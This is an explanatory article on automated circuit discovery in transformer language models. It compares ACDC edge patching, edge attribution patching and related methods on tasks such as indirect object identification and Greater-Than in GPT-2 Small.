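# Automated circuit discovery in transformer language models: edge patching compared with edge and weight pruning

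## Circuits, edges and ablation in a transformer

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that researchers propose as the mechanism for a particular task. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings instead of from its inputs and outputs alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach from the "Circuits" research programme, which Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, to later work on language models. Researchers first found circuits by hand, but since 2023 they have automated part of the search. Some programs overwrite the signal on one connection at a time and measure how much the output changes; others use gradient descent to learn a mask that marks which connections or weights to keep. Both kinds look for the smallest part of a model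 that still behaves like the whole, and its size depends a good deal on how the researcher runs the test.

The meaning of "circuit" has changed over time. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses: Olah's group meant a set of features and the weighted connections between them, some later authors meant a set of attention heads, and the first automated method meant a set of connections between heads and other components. Most automated methods still use the last meaning.

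### The residual stream and its edges

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes it through a stack of layers, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A fixed function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

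These components do not hand their outputs down a chain. Each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and each later component takes the total so far as its input. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer of one block, containing two heads and an MLP. Write x₀ for the embedded input text, h₁ and h₂ for the two heads and f for the MLP. The output is then

x₁ = x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀) + f(x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀))

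In the circuit literature, an edge is one term in one component's input. In this line, the output receives four terms (the input x₀, each head's contribution and the MLP's contribution), the MLP receives the three terms inside the brackets, and each head receives only x₀. The model therefore has 4 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 9 edges. The components are the nodes, and the nodes and edges together form the model's computational graph. Head 1 has two outgoing edges, one to the MLP and one to the output, and a researcher can intervene on either and leave the other unchanged.

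In deeper models too, a component's input is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all upstream components, so a head in the first layer has a direct edge to the last layer's MLP. The number of edges therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

Most automated methods divide the graph further, because an attention head uses its input in three ways. It computes a query from the current position, and a key and a value from each position it can attend to. The match between query and key sets how much attention each position gets, and the values, weighted by that attention, determine what the head adds to the residual stream. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the search program ACDC, gives each head separate query, key and value nodes, each with its own incoming edges, and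 an output node with the outgoing edges. A search can then find that an earlier component affects only how a head distributes its attention. With this split, the nine-edge example has thirteen edges.

Most of the experiments use GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Counting layers from zero, layer n has 13n + 1 possible sources before it (13 components per earlier layer, plus the embedding). Each head takes three edges from every source, the MLP takes one edge from every source and one from each head in its own layer, and the final output takes 157 edges. The whole model therefore has 32,491 edges. Conmy and colleagues report 32,923, which matches this total plus the three internal links between query, key, value and output in each of the 144 heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit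 Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compare proportions of edges with ACDC's because their AutoCircuit library leaves some kinds of edge out of the count. Without the query, key and value split, the total is only 11,611, so an edge count is hard to interpret without knowing how the graph was defined. Larger models have far more edges. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, count 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B.

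### Two tasks and their corrupted prompts

Researchers look for circuits for narrow behaviours rather than for language in general. They pick a behaviour that the model shows reliably and whose answer they can score from a single token.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the most studied example, indirect object identification (IOI). A clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. To corrupt a prompt, they filled its name slots with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged and a name is still the natural continuation, but no name occurs twice, so nothing singles out one person as the answer.

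Greater-Than comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. The clean prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should favour two-digit endings above 32. The corrupted prompt replaces the start year's last two digits with 01, giving "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". Almost any ending is now acceptable, so a component that favours years after 1732 on the clean prompt will favour years after 1701 on the corrupted one, and so promote answers that are wrong for the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues varied the noun over 120 words for things that have a duration. They left out years that are a single token in GPT-2, such as 1700, because the model's input would never contain those years split into a century and a two-digit ending.

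### Cutting one edge

A researcher can test whether an edge matters by removing its influence and looking at the output. This is called ablation, and there are several ways to do it because removing a term from a sum requires deciding what to put in its place. One example is the edge from head 1 to the MLP in the one-block model. Let x₀′ be the embedded corrupted prompt.

| Ablation | What the MLP receives | What the MLP loses |
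|---|---|---|
| None | x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀) | Nothing |
| Zero | x₀ + h₂(x₀) | Everything head 1 contributes |
| Mean | x₀ + (average of h₁) + h₂(x₀) | Whatever varies across the reference prompts |
| Interchange | x₀ + h₁(x₀′) + h₂(x₀) | Whatever differs between the clean and corrupted prompt |

In all three cases, head 1's direct contribution to the output stays the same. Node patching, unlike edge patching, would overwrite h₁(x₀) in both the MLP's input and the output, and so affect every path out of the head.

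Zero ablation is the bluntest method because it sets the whole term to zero. Part of what a head adds may be the same on every prompt, and later components may rely on that constant as an offset, which zero ablation removes along with the prompt-specific information. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and switched to mean ablation, which keeps the constant part. On IOI, mean ablation removes the information about which name a head is passing on but preserves the signal that it is passing on a name.

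Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so a mean over those prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names. They averaged separately within each template because the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

Interchange ablation, which Miller and colleagues call resample ablation, runs the model on the corrupted prompt, stores the activations and substitutes one of them. Lawrence Chan and colleagues defended it in 2022 because the substitute is a value the model actually produces, whereas they argued that zeros and averages move a model too far from any state it could reach by itself. Conmy and colleagues report that argument, but say they preferred interchange because more interpretability projects had used it. Interchange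 can also add information. If the corrupted prompt has a definite answer of its own, the substituted activation pushes the model toward that answer. Miller and colleagues saw this on a task with three possible answers, naming the sport that an athlete plays. The model scored about 33%, the level of chance, with every edge mean-ablated, but 0% with interchange ablation, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport.

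Yu and colleagues still defend zero ablation because they think a circuit should work on its own. Researchers continue to disagree about which of the three types of ablation to use.

### Measuring what a circuit does

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate every edge outside it at once and run the model on clean prompts. They treat the resulting output as the circuit's output. The circuit's faithfulness is how close this output is to the full model's, which they measure in several ways.

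Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two complete probability distributions. If P(t) is the probability the full model gives to token t and Q(t) the probability the circuit gives it, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It requires no notion of a right answer, so it applies to any next-token task, and it penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse.

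Logit difference compares the logits of two tokens. For the IOI prompt above, it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The percentage of logit difference recovered is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, multiplied by 100. It is 100% when the two match and negative when the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit. It can also exceed 100%, which makes logit difference risky to maximise. Conmy and colleagues obtained IOI subgraphs with differences above 15, several times the full model's. For Greater-Than, where many answers are right, Hanna and colleagues used the total probability of years after the start year minus the total probability of all other years. GPT-2 Small averages 81.7%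 on that measure.

Task accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit gets the answer right. Yu and colleagues measure it with everything outside the circuit set to zero, and call the result functional faithfulness or, more recently, functional fidelity. Reported accuracy can differ even for the same model and task. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small ranks the right name above the other one on 99.3% of IOI prompts, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model on the task. The prompts or the scoring may differ. Ranking "Mary" above "John" is much easier than ranking it above every other token in the vocabulary, and in Wang and colleagues' data the right name's average probability was only 49%.

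Density and sparsity measure a circuit's size. Density is the share of edges (or of weights, for methods that prune weights) that the circuit keeps, and sparsity is the share it discards.

### The IOI circuit that researchers found by hand

Faithfulness and size are not enough to determine whether a circuit is the right one, and the hand-made IOI circuit shows why. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a technique they called path patching. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its value on a three-name prompt and kept the heads whose replacement changed the logit difference most. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced those, and repeated this towards the input. They found 26 of the 144 heads, which they grouped into seven classes, and could explain the procedure in a way that a person can follow. Duplicate Token Heads detect that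 "John" has occurred before, with help from Induction Heads and Previous Token Heads. S-Inhibition Heads use that signal to steer attention away from "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The last two classes were a surprise. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the right answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads do little until the ordinary Name Movers are ablated, and then replace them. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

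With everything outside the 26 heads mean-ablated, the circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference, a recovery of 87%. A cruder circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1. Faithfulness alone therefore gives no reason to include the backup heads, although the model plainly contains them, so Wang and colleagues added two criteria. Let F(·) be the average logit difference of whatever part of the model is left running, M the model and C the circuit.

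Completeness requires that the circuit and the model behave similarly when the same nodes are removed from both. For every set K of nodes in the circuit, the gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for the right answer, and a circuit includes only one. The circuit is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because if that mechanism is removed from both, the circuit fails while the model still answers correctly using the other. When K is the whole circuit, completeness requires that the complement, meaning the model without the circuit, be unable to do the task. Yu and colleagues test only this case, by checking that the complement's accuracy falls to about chance.

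Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary nodes. For each node v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other circuit nodes such that removing v after K clearly changes F. K is removed first because removing a node has little effect while another node that duplicates its function is still in place.

The 26-head circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads barely did, with the smallest contributions around 1% of the model's logit difference. It did well on the completeness test when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, but a greedy search for the most damaging K found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full logit difference of 3.56. The best-known circuit in the field is therefore incomplete by the test of the paper that introduced it, and later papers that score a circuit-discovery program by its overlap with this circuit are using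 an incomplete reference.

Hanna and colleagues found their Greater-Than circuit in a similar way. It consists mainly of the MLPs in four late layers and a few attention heads that pass them the start year. Corrupting the activations everywhere outside the circuit preserved 89.5% of the model's original probability difference, while corrupting only the circuit reduced it to −36.6%.

Turning such findings into a list of edges takes some interpretation, since Wang and colleagues studied heads and left out the MLPs. Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, a density of about 3%, and their version of the Greater-Than circuit has 262.

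### The search as an optimisation problem

Bhaskar and colleagues state what an automated method is after. Let G be the set of all edges in the model and C the set in the circuit. Given pairs of a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′, find the C that minimises

average over pairs of D( model's output on x ‖ circuit's output on x and x′ )

subject to 1 − |C| / |G| ≥ c

where D is a measure of discrepancy, usually KL divergence, and c is the sparsity the researcher demands. The corrupted prompt appears in the circuit's output because the ablated edges carry its activations. Change the ablation or the set of prompts and the quantity to be minimised changes too, so the best circuit may be a different one. Nor does the formula say how sparse a circuit should be. It defines a best circuit for each value of c, and someone has to decide how much divergence is tolerable.

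The nine-edge model has only 2⁹ = 512 subsets of edges, so one could solve this by trying them all. GPT-2 Small has 2³²⁴⁹¹ subsets, a number with more than 9,700 digits. Even the number of circuits with exactly 1,000 edges has over 1,900 digits. Scoring each edge once and keeping the highest scorers would take little compute, but the effect of removing an edge depends on which others have already been removed, as with the backup heads. Every practical method searches a tiny part of this space, and none is guaranteed to find the best circuit.

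Conmy and colleagues noticed that the people doing this by hand had all followed much the same routine, and they set it out in three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out, and a metric for how well the model performs it.
2. Choose how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads and MLPs, into separate query, key and value nodes, or into individual neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position. This fixes the computational graph.
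3. Patch nodes and edges again and again, removing as many as possible while the behaviour survives.

Researchers then repeat these steps with altered prompts or a different level of detail until the explanation satisfies them. Conmy and colleagues automated only the third step. Researchers still choose the task and the graph, and work out what each surviving component does.

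## The ACDC search, which patches one edge at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the patching step. It starts from the whole model, tries removing each edge in turn, and keeps only the edges whose removal noticeably changes the output. Conmy and colleagues published it in 2023, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer methods.

### The algorithm line by line

The researcher supplies the computational graph G, a set of clean prompts, a set of corrupted prompts and a threshold τ (tau), which is a small positive number. ACDC runs the model once on the corrupted prompts and stores every activation. It then prunes a subgraph H as follows:

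1. Set H equal to G, so that the search begins with every edge in place.
2. Sort the nodes in reverse topological order, in which every node comes before the nodes that feed into it. The output comes first and the input last.
3. Take the next node v and go through its parents, which are the nodes with an edge into v.
4. For each parent w, remove the edge from w to v temporarily. Along this edge, v now receives w's activation from the corrupted prompt, as happens along every edge that ACDC has already removed.
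5. Run the model on the clean prompts and measure how much the KL divergence from the full model has risen.
6. If the rise is below τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
7. When no nodes remain, return H.

The test in steps 5 and 6 is

D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

where D is the KL divergence between the two outputs, averaged over the prompts. The second term is the divergence of H as it stands after all earlier removals, so the test measures only the extra damage from this one edge. The rise can also be negative, if removing the edge brings the output closer to the full model's, and ACDC then removes the edge whatever the threshold.

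In the nine-edge model, ACDC tests the four edges into the output, then the three into the MLP, then the one into each head. If it has removed both of head 1's outgoing edges by the time it reaches head 1, that head can no longer affect the output. Cutting the edge from the input to head 1 then leaves the divergence unchanged, so ACDC removes that edge too. Working backwards from the output therefore saves effort, because a program can remove every edge into a node that has no outgoing edges left without testing it.

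### Two redundant edges

The circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests a node's parents, which reverse topological order leaves unspecified. Suppose edges A and B carry the same signal into an MLP, and the MLP needs only one of them. The divergence is 0 with both edges in place, 0.01 with either one removed, and 1.20 with both removed. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other.

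If ACDC tests A first, the divergence rises by 0.01 and ACDC removes A. Removing B as well would raise the divergence from 0.01 to 1.20, so ACDC keeps B. If it tests B first, it removes B and keeps A. Both circuits have a divergence of 0.01 and look equally faithful, but neither is complete. A method that scored each edge once against the full model would do worse, since it would measure 0.01 for both edges, remove both and end with a divergence of 1.20.

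Conmy and colleagues built this case into a transformer with one layer and two heads. Its MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If x and y are each 0 or 1, the result is 1 when either input is 1, which makes the MLP an OR gate. ACDC found one of the two inputs and dropped the other.

In their other experiments they tested parents from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower. On one task, induction, they got better results by testing each layer's heads in increasing order. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so neither direction has a theoretical justification. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on GPT-2 Small by shuffling the order of heads within each layer and rerunning ACDC on IOI at a fixed threshold of 0.00398. The circuits had 353 edges on average and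 answered 90.75% of prompts correctly. Only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, while 608 appeared in at least one. The shared set can only shrink with more runs, so the ratio of 174 to 608 is not very informative by itself, but about half the edges in a typical ACDC circuit on this task were missing from at least one other run.

A possible remedy is to test each edge in both directions. ACDC uses noising, which inserts corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising restores clean activations to a corrupted run. In the example, restoring either A or B is enough to bring the signal back, so denoising identifies both. But if the MLP needs A and B together (an AND gate), restoring one alone has no effect, so denoising misses both, while noising finds them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combined the two tests in ACDC and two other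 search methods. On IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task, removing the combined circuits from GPT-2 Small hurt performance more than removing ordinary circuits of the same size, as expected if the combined circuits are more complete.

They also grouped the edges ACDC found on IOI by gate type. Edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function in the hand-made circuit, while edges into an AND gate tended to come from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates join backup routes.

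The combined test made ACDC only slightly more stable across random seeds. Pairs of 1,000-edge circuits for IOI differed by about 22 fewer edges, out of a possible 2,000. Chen, Yang and colleagues also concede that the combined circuits are not significantly more faithful. The circuits are useful because they show what an ordinary search leaves out.

Edges can also depend on each other along a path, when one component's effect passes through the next. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skill Path* that ablating edges one at a time loses these dependencies. They first prune with ACDC and then study whole chains of components, keeping those that often appear in the circuits for the original texts but not in those for two kinds of altered text. When they removed the chains for a skill, GPT-2 Small almost never produced its original answer, while removing 500 random chains had a much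 smaller effect. However, the chains cannot reproduce the model's output by themselves, so neither KL divergence nor task accuracy can measure how good they are.

### Many small errors

ACDC limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.05 and removing any one of twenty edges adds 0.04 to the divergence, regardless of which others are already gone. Removing the first edge raises the divergence from 0 to 0.04, and removing the second raises it from 0.04 to 0.08. Each increase is below the threshold, so ACDC removes all twenty edges and the divergence ends at 0.8, sixteen times the threshold. Yet it would keep a single edge whose removal adds 0.06. If τ were 0.03, ACDC would keep all twenty edges, so a slight change in τ can add or remove a large group of edges at once.

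If ACDC removes n edges at a threshold of τ, the final divergence is less than nτ. For GPT-2 Small, removing 32,000 edges at a threshold of 0.01 gives an upper bound of 320, which is too loose to be useful.

When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model with 1,377 edges, the final divergence far exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.005, ACDC kept 258 edges and the divergence was 0.33, or 66 times the threshold. At 0.095, it kept 34 edges and the divergence was 1.2, about 13 times the threshold. On average, each removal added far less divergence than the threshold allowed, but ACDC made more than a thousand removals. A researcher therefore has to measure the finished circuit's divergence separately, because it can't be inferred from τ. ACDC also never restores an edge after accepting its removal, even if a later removal makes that edge important.

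### Six test tasks

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on six tasks. For five of them they had a circuit to compare with.

| Task | Model | Correct output | Edges in reference circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | The name that occurs only once | 1,041 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 Small | A two-digit ending later than the start year | 262 |
| Docstring | 4 layers, attention only | The next argument name in a Python function's documentation | 37 |
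| tracr-xproportion | Compiled | The share of x's so far, at each position | 10 |
| tracr-reverse | Compiled, 3 layers | The input list in reverse | 15 |
| Induction | 2 layers, attention only | The token that followed the current one last time | None |

Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had worked out the Docstring circuit by hand. The two compiled models come from tracr, a tool by David Lindner and colleagues that turns a short program into transformer weights. These two reference circuits are more trustworthy than the other three because they are known from the programs.

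Conmy and colleagues treated the search as a classification problem in which each edge is either in the reference circuit or not. The true-positive rate is the share of the reference's edges that the method finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it wrongly includes. A low threshold gives a large circuit, so both rates are high. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over a range of thresholds, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the curve in one number. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random guessing gives about 0.5. They joined the points on the curve pessimistically, which can push a weak result below 0.5.

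Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods, which they adapted for circuit discovery. Subnetwork Probing learns a mask over whole components by gradient descent. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters and keeps those with the highest scores. Both methods select nodes, so the researchers counted every edge between two selected nodes as part of the circuit. The first three columns of results use interchange ablation, and the last shows ACDC with zero ablation.

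| Task | Quantity optimised | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP | ACDC, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.906 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 | 0.447 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 | 0.491 |
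| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 | 0.929 |
| tracr-xproportion | Squared error | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| tracr-reverse | Squared error | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 1.000 |

With KL divergence and interchange ablation, ACDC has the highest AUC on all three language tasks. With the task's own metric, it still has the highest AUC on Docstring but a lower AUC than both other methods on IOI and Greater-Than. According to the main text, ACDC also outperformed both on tracr-reverse, but the appendix table lists 0.200 for ACDC and 0.577 for HISP. Zero ablation makes ACDC's results worse on IOI and Docstring but perfect on the compiled models.

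Scoring nodes rather than edges is fairer to the two node-based methods. ACDC still led on the three language tasks, with AUCs between 0.880 and 0.950, when all methods optimised KL divergence. When they optimised the task's own metric, Subnetwork Probing was slightly ahead on all three. Conmy and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether ACDC or Subnetwork Probing is better overall.

### What ACDC found

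The best-known result comes from the Greater-Than task. ACDC selected 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the hand-made circuit. They covered all five types of component in that circuit and included a route from the first MLP through attention heads in the middle layers to the late MLPs. However, they made up only 26% of the circuit's 262 edges. The run optimised the difference in probability between right and wrong years, at a threshold of 0.01585. Over the full range of thresholds, ACDC scored only 0.461 with that metric, so the result depends on a well-chosen threshold.

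On IOI, a run with a threshold of 0.0575 that did not split heads into query, key and value found nine heads. All nine were among the 26 that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified by hand, and they were enough to perform the task. However, the test used only 50 prompts from a single template.

For Docstring, a 34-edge ACDC circuit had a divergence of 1.2, close to the 1.1 of the 37-edge reference. ACDC also recovered a head that Heimersheim and Janiak had added only later, to improve performance, and showed where it fits in the circuit. It missed a minor supporting head at this threshold but found it in larger circuits. Because the graph did not separate token positions, ACDC could not show that another head does different jobs at two positions. Heimersheim and Janiak had found this by looking at each position separately.

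The induction task made it possible to compare the methods without a reference circuit. A model performs induction when, for example, it has seen "Vernon Dursley" and completes a later "Petunia Durs" with "ley". Conmy and colleagues took 40 sequences of 300 tokens from web text and measured the KL divergence only at the tokens that induction predicts. They plotted each circuit's divergence on held-out text against its number of edges, out of 305 in the model. The better method has lower divergence at the same number of edges. ACDC had a slight advantage once circuits had more than about 20 edges. All three methods generally achieved lower divergence with zero ablation than with interchange, which Conmy and colleagues could not fully explain. They also shuffled the model's weights to check whether a method would find circuits in a network that cannot do the task.

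Chris Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC on a behaviour that had no known circuit. GPT-2 Small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They gave the important token positions their own nodes, and ACDC returned a circuit in which information about the name travels through the position of the word "is". An MLP at that position had more incoming connections than any other node. ACDC narrowed the search, but the researchers still had to test this explanation. They checked that the heads in the circuit attend to the expected words in an ordinary run of the model, and patched intermediate nodes to confirm that the route matters.

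### Missing heads, metrics and references

Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC tends to miss the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the right answer on IOI. If the objective is a high logit difference, removing a negative head improves the score, so ACDC removes it at any threshold. KL divergence rises when a negative head is removed, because the output moves away from the full model's, but the rise is small, so ACDC kept these heads only at very low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.00398, it returned a circuit of 443 edges that included edges between negative heads, but also several heads that are not in the hand-made circuit.

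Conmy and colleagues also tried a test that required the subgraph to match the model's logit difference instead of exceeding it. This was unstable, because once the subgraph's logit difference is above the model's, ACDC starts to discard components it would otherwise keep. During one run of an early version that maximised logit difference, the value swung between 1.5 and 5.0. Another test, which removed an edge only if the metric barely changed in either direction, did worse still on IOI. They recommend KL divergence as the least flawed option, though on Docstring a circuit of 98 edges found by optimising logit difference also gave good results.

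The choice of corrupted prompts matters as much as the metric. In the compiled models, some components respond only to a token's position. Changing the tokens leaves those components' activations the same, so patching them has no effect and ACDC discards them. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the corrupted inputs to find these components. More generally, ACDC cannot find a component whose activation is the same on clean and corrupted prompts, however much the model relies on it.

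The hand-made references are another weakness, since they probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. For IOI, the reference has a KL divergence of 0.44 from the model and a logit difference of 3.24, against the model's 4.11. For Greater-Than, more than half of the reference's edges would have led into the queries of the middle-layer heads, so Conmy and colleagues compromised by including only the connections from early MLPs. The model may therefore use some edges that count as false positives, and the AUCs measure agreement with earlier researchers more than correctness.

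### Why the search is slow

ACDC performs one test per edge, and each test requires running the model again on all the clean prompts. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) breaks the compute ACDC needs down into the number of edges examined and the compute per intervention. A high threshold reduces the number of edges examined because it disconnects many nodes early, and ACDC can then skip the edges into them. Finding the nine-head IOI circuit took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor (GPU). Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

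Each decision also depends on the removals before it, so testing all the edges at once would change the method. Testing them in sequence lets ACDC keep one of two redundant edges.

A larger model has more edges to test, and each run takes more computation. CodeLlama-13B has about 119 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small and about 111 times as many parameters. If the computation per run is proportional to the number of parameters, testing every edge in CodeLlama-13B takes roughly 13,000 times as much computation as in GPT-2 Small.

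*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computing resources each test needs through per attention head quantization. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, which makes a model faster and smaller. But quantizing the whole model to 8 bits ruins ACDC's results, lowering its AUC on IOI from 0.98 to 0.53. According to the paper, the smallest step in the 8-bit format is about 0.016, so the effect of patching an unimportant or moderately important edge can round to zero. Small contributions also disappear when the model adds them to much larger numbers in the residual stream.

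Because ACDC tests one edge at a time, PAHQ keeps only the attention head at the start of that edge in 32-bit precision. It runs the other heads in 8 bits and the MLPs and other components in a 16-bit format. It stores the 32-bit weights in ordinary memory and copies them to the GPU as needed. The order of the tests is known in advance, so PAHQ can fetch the next head's weights while the current test is running. Without any of this overlap, a run took 94 minutes instead of 20.

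On IOI with GPT-2 Small and a threshold of 0.001, PAHQ cut ACDC's running time from 99 minutes to 21 and its memory use from 6.2 to 4.2 gigabytes. The AUC also fell, from 0.98 to 0.96 on IOI, from 0.91 to 0.87 on Greater-Than and from 0.95 to 0.89 on Docstring. Both methods were run on the same set-up, so these figures can be compared with each other, but not with the 2023 results, in which ACDC's AUC on IOI was only 0.869.

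Wang, Yang and colleagues also ran PAHQ on larger versions of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL, and obtained circuits with divergences between 0.85 and 0.93 at a threshold of 0.01. They did not have enough compute to run ordinary ACDC on those models, so it is unclear how much the lower precision reduced accuracy there. They acknowledge that PAHQ does not solve the problem of scale. It makes each test about five times faster but leaves the number of tests almost unchanged.

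## Edge attribution patching, which estimates every edge from gradients

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges at once. Neel Nanda proposed the underlying approximation, attribution patching, in 2023. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) turned it into a method for finding circuits.

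### The first-order estimate

Let L be the metric, for instance the logit difference on IOI, and let e be the activation that an edge carries from node u to node v. Patching the edge changes e from its clean value to its corrupted one. If L depended on e in a straight line, the change in L would be exactly the change in e times the slope. The real dependence is curved, but the straight line still gives an estimate (the first-order term of a Taylor series):

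L(e_corr) − L(e_clean) ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

The activation is a vector, so the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the products. The slope ∂L/∂e is the gradient at the clean activation.

The residual stream simplifies both factors. The edge carries u's output, z_u, whichever node it leads to. And since v's input is the sum of everything that arrives there, a small change to any incoming edge affects L exactly as the same change to the total would. Every edge into v therefore has the same gradient, namely the gradient at v's input, written ∇_v L. The score becomes

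score(u → v) = (z_u′ − z_u) · ∇_v L

where z_u′ is u's output on the corrupted prompt.

One forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives z_u′ for every node, and one on the clean prompt gives every z_u. A single backward pass, as in training, then gives ∇_v L for every node. In the nine-edge model, four nodes send signals and four receive them, so all nine scores can be computed from four activation differences and four gradients. Head 1's edges to the MLP and to the output share an activation difference and differ only in the gradient. In GPT-2 Small, all 32,491 scores can be computed from 157 differences and 445 gradients, whereas ACDC might need a separate test for each edge.

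Syed and colleagues average each edge's score over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top k. One ranking gives a circuit for every value of k, whereas ACDC has to be rerun for each threshold. Ranking by absolute score also lets EAP keep components that make the right answer less likely. On IOI, the edges from Name Mover Heads mostly have negative scores, because patching them lowers the logit difference, and the edges from Negative Name Mover Heads mostly have positive scores. EAP can keep both, while ACDC discards the negative heads when it optimises logit difference.

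The top k edges may not form a connected graph. If they include a head's outgoing edge but none of its incoming edges, the head receives only corrupted input and contributes nothing. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step they add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. This gives every node a path to the output, but a node can still lack an input, so they delete such nodes afterwards.

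### A poor approximation that finds known circuits

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, using the hand-made circuits as references. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. EAP's average AUC across the tasks was higher than that of every earlier method.

This is odd, because EAP only estimates the quantity that ACDC measures, and it does so badly. Syed and colleagues patched each edge on Docstring and compared the measured effects with EAP's scores. The scores explained only 27% of the variance and tended to overstate an edge's effect by a factor of about two. The worst errors involved edges from the embeddings, where the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

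A method can get a good AUC without accurate scores, as long as it ranks the reference circuit's edges above the others. The two methods also test edges under different conditions, since EAP scores each edge in the intact model and ACDC tests it after any earlier removals. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave better results on Docstring than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend using the two in that order.

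### When the gradient is flat

The linear estimate fails badly when the model's response has levelled off. Suppose the metric is the sigmoid of an activation a, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and a is 6 on the clean input and −6 on the corrupted input. Patching lowers the metric from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a drop of about 0.995. But the slope of the sigmoid at 6 is only 0.00247, so EAP estimates a drop of 12 × 0.00247, or about 0.03, which makes an edge that determines almost the entire output look irrelevant.

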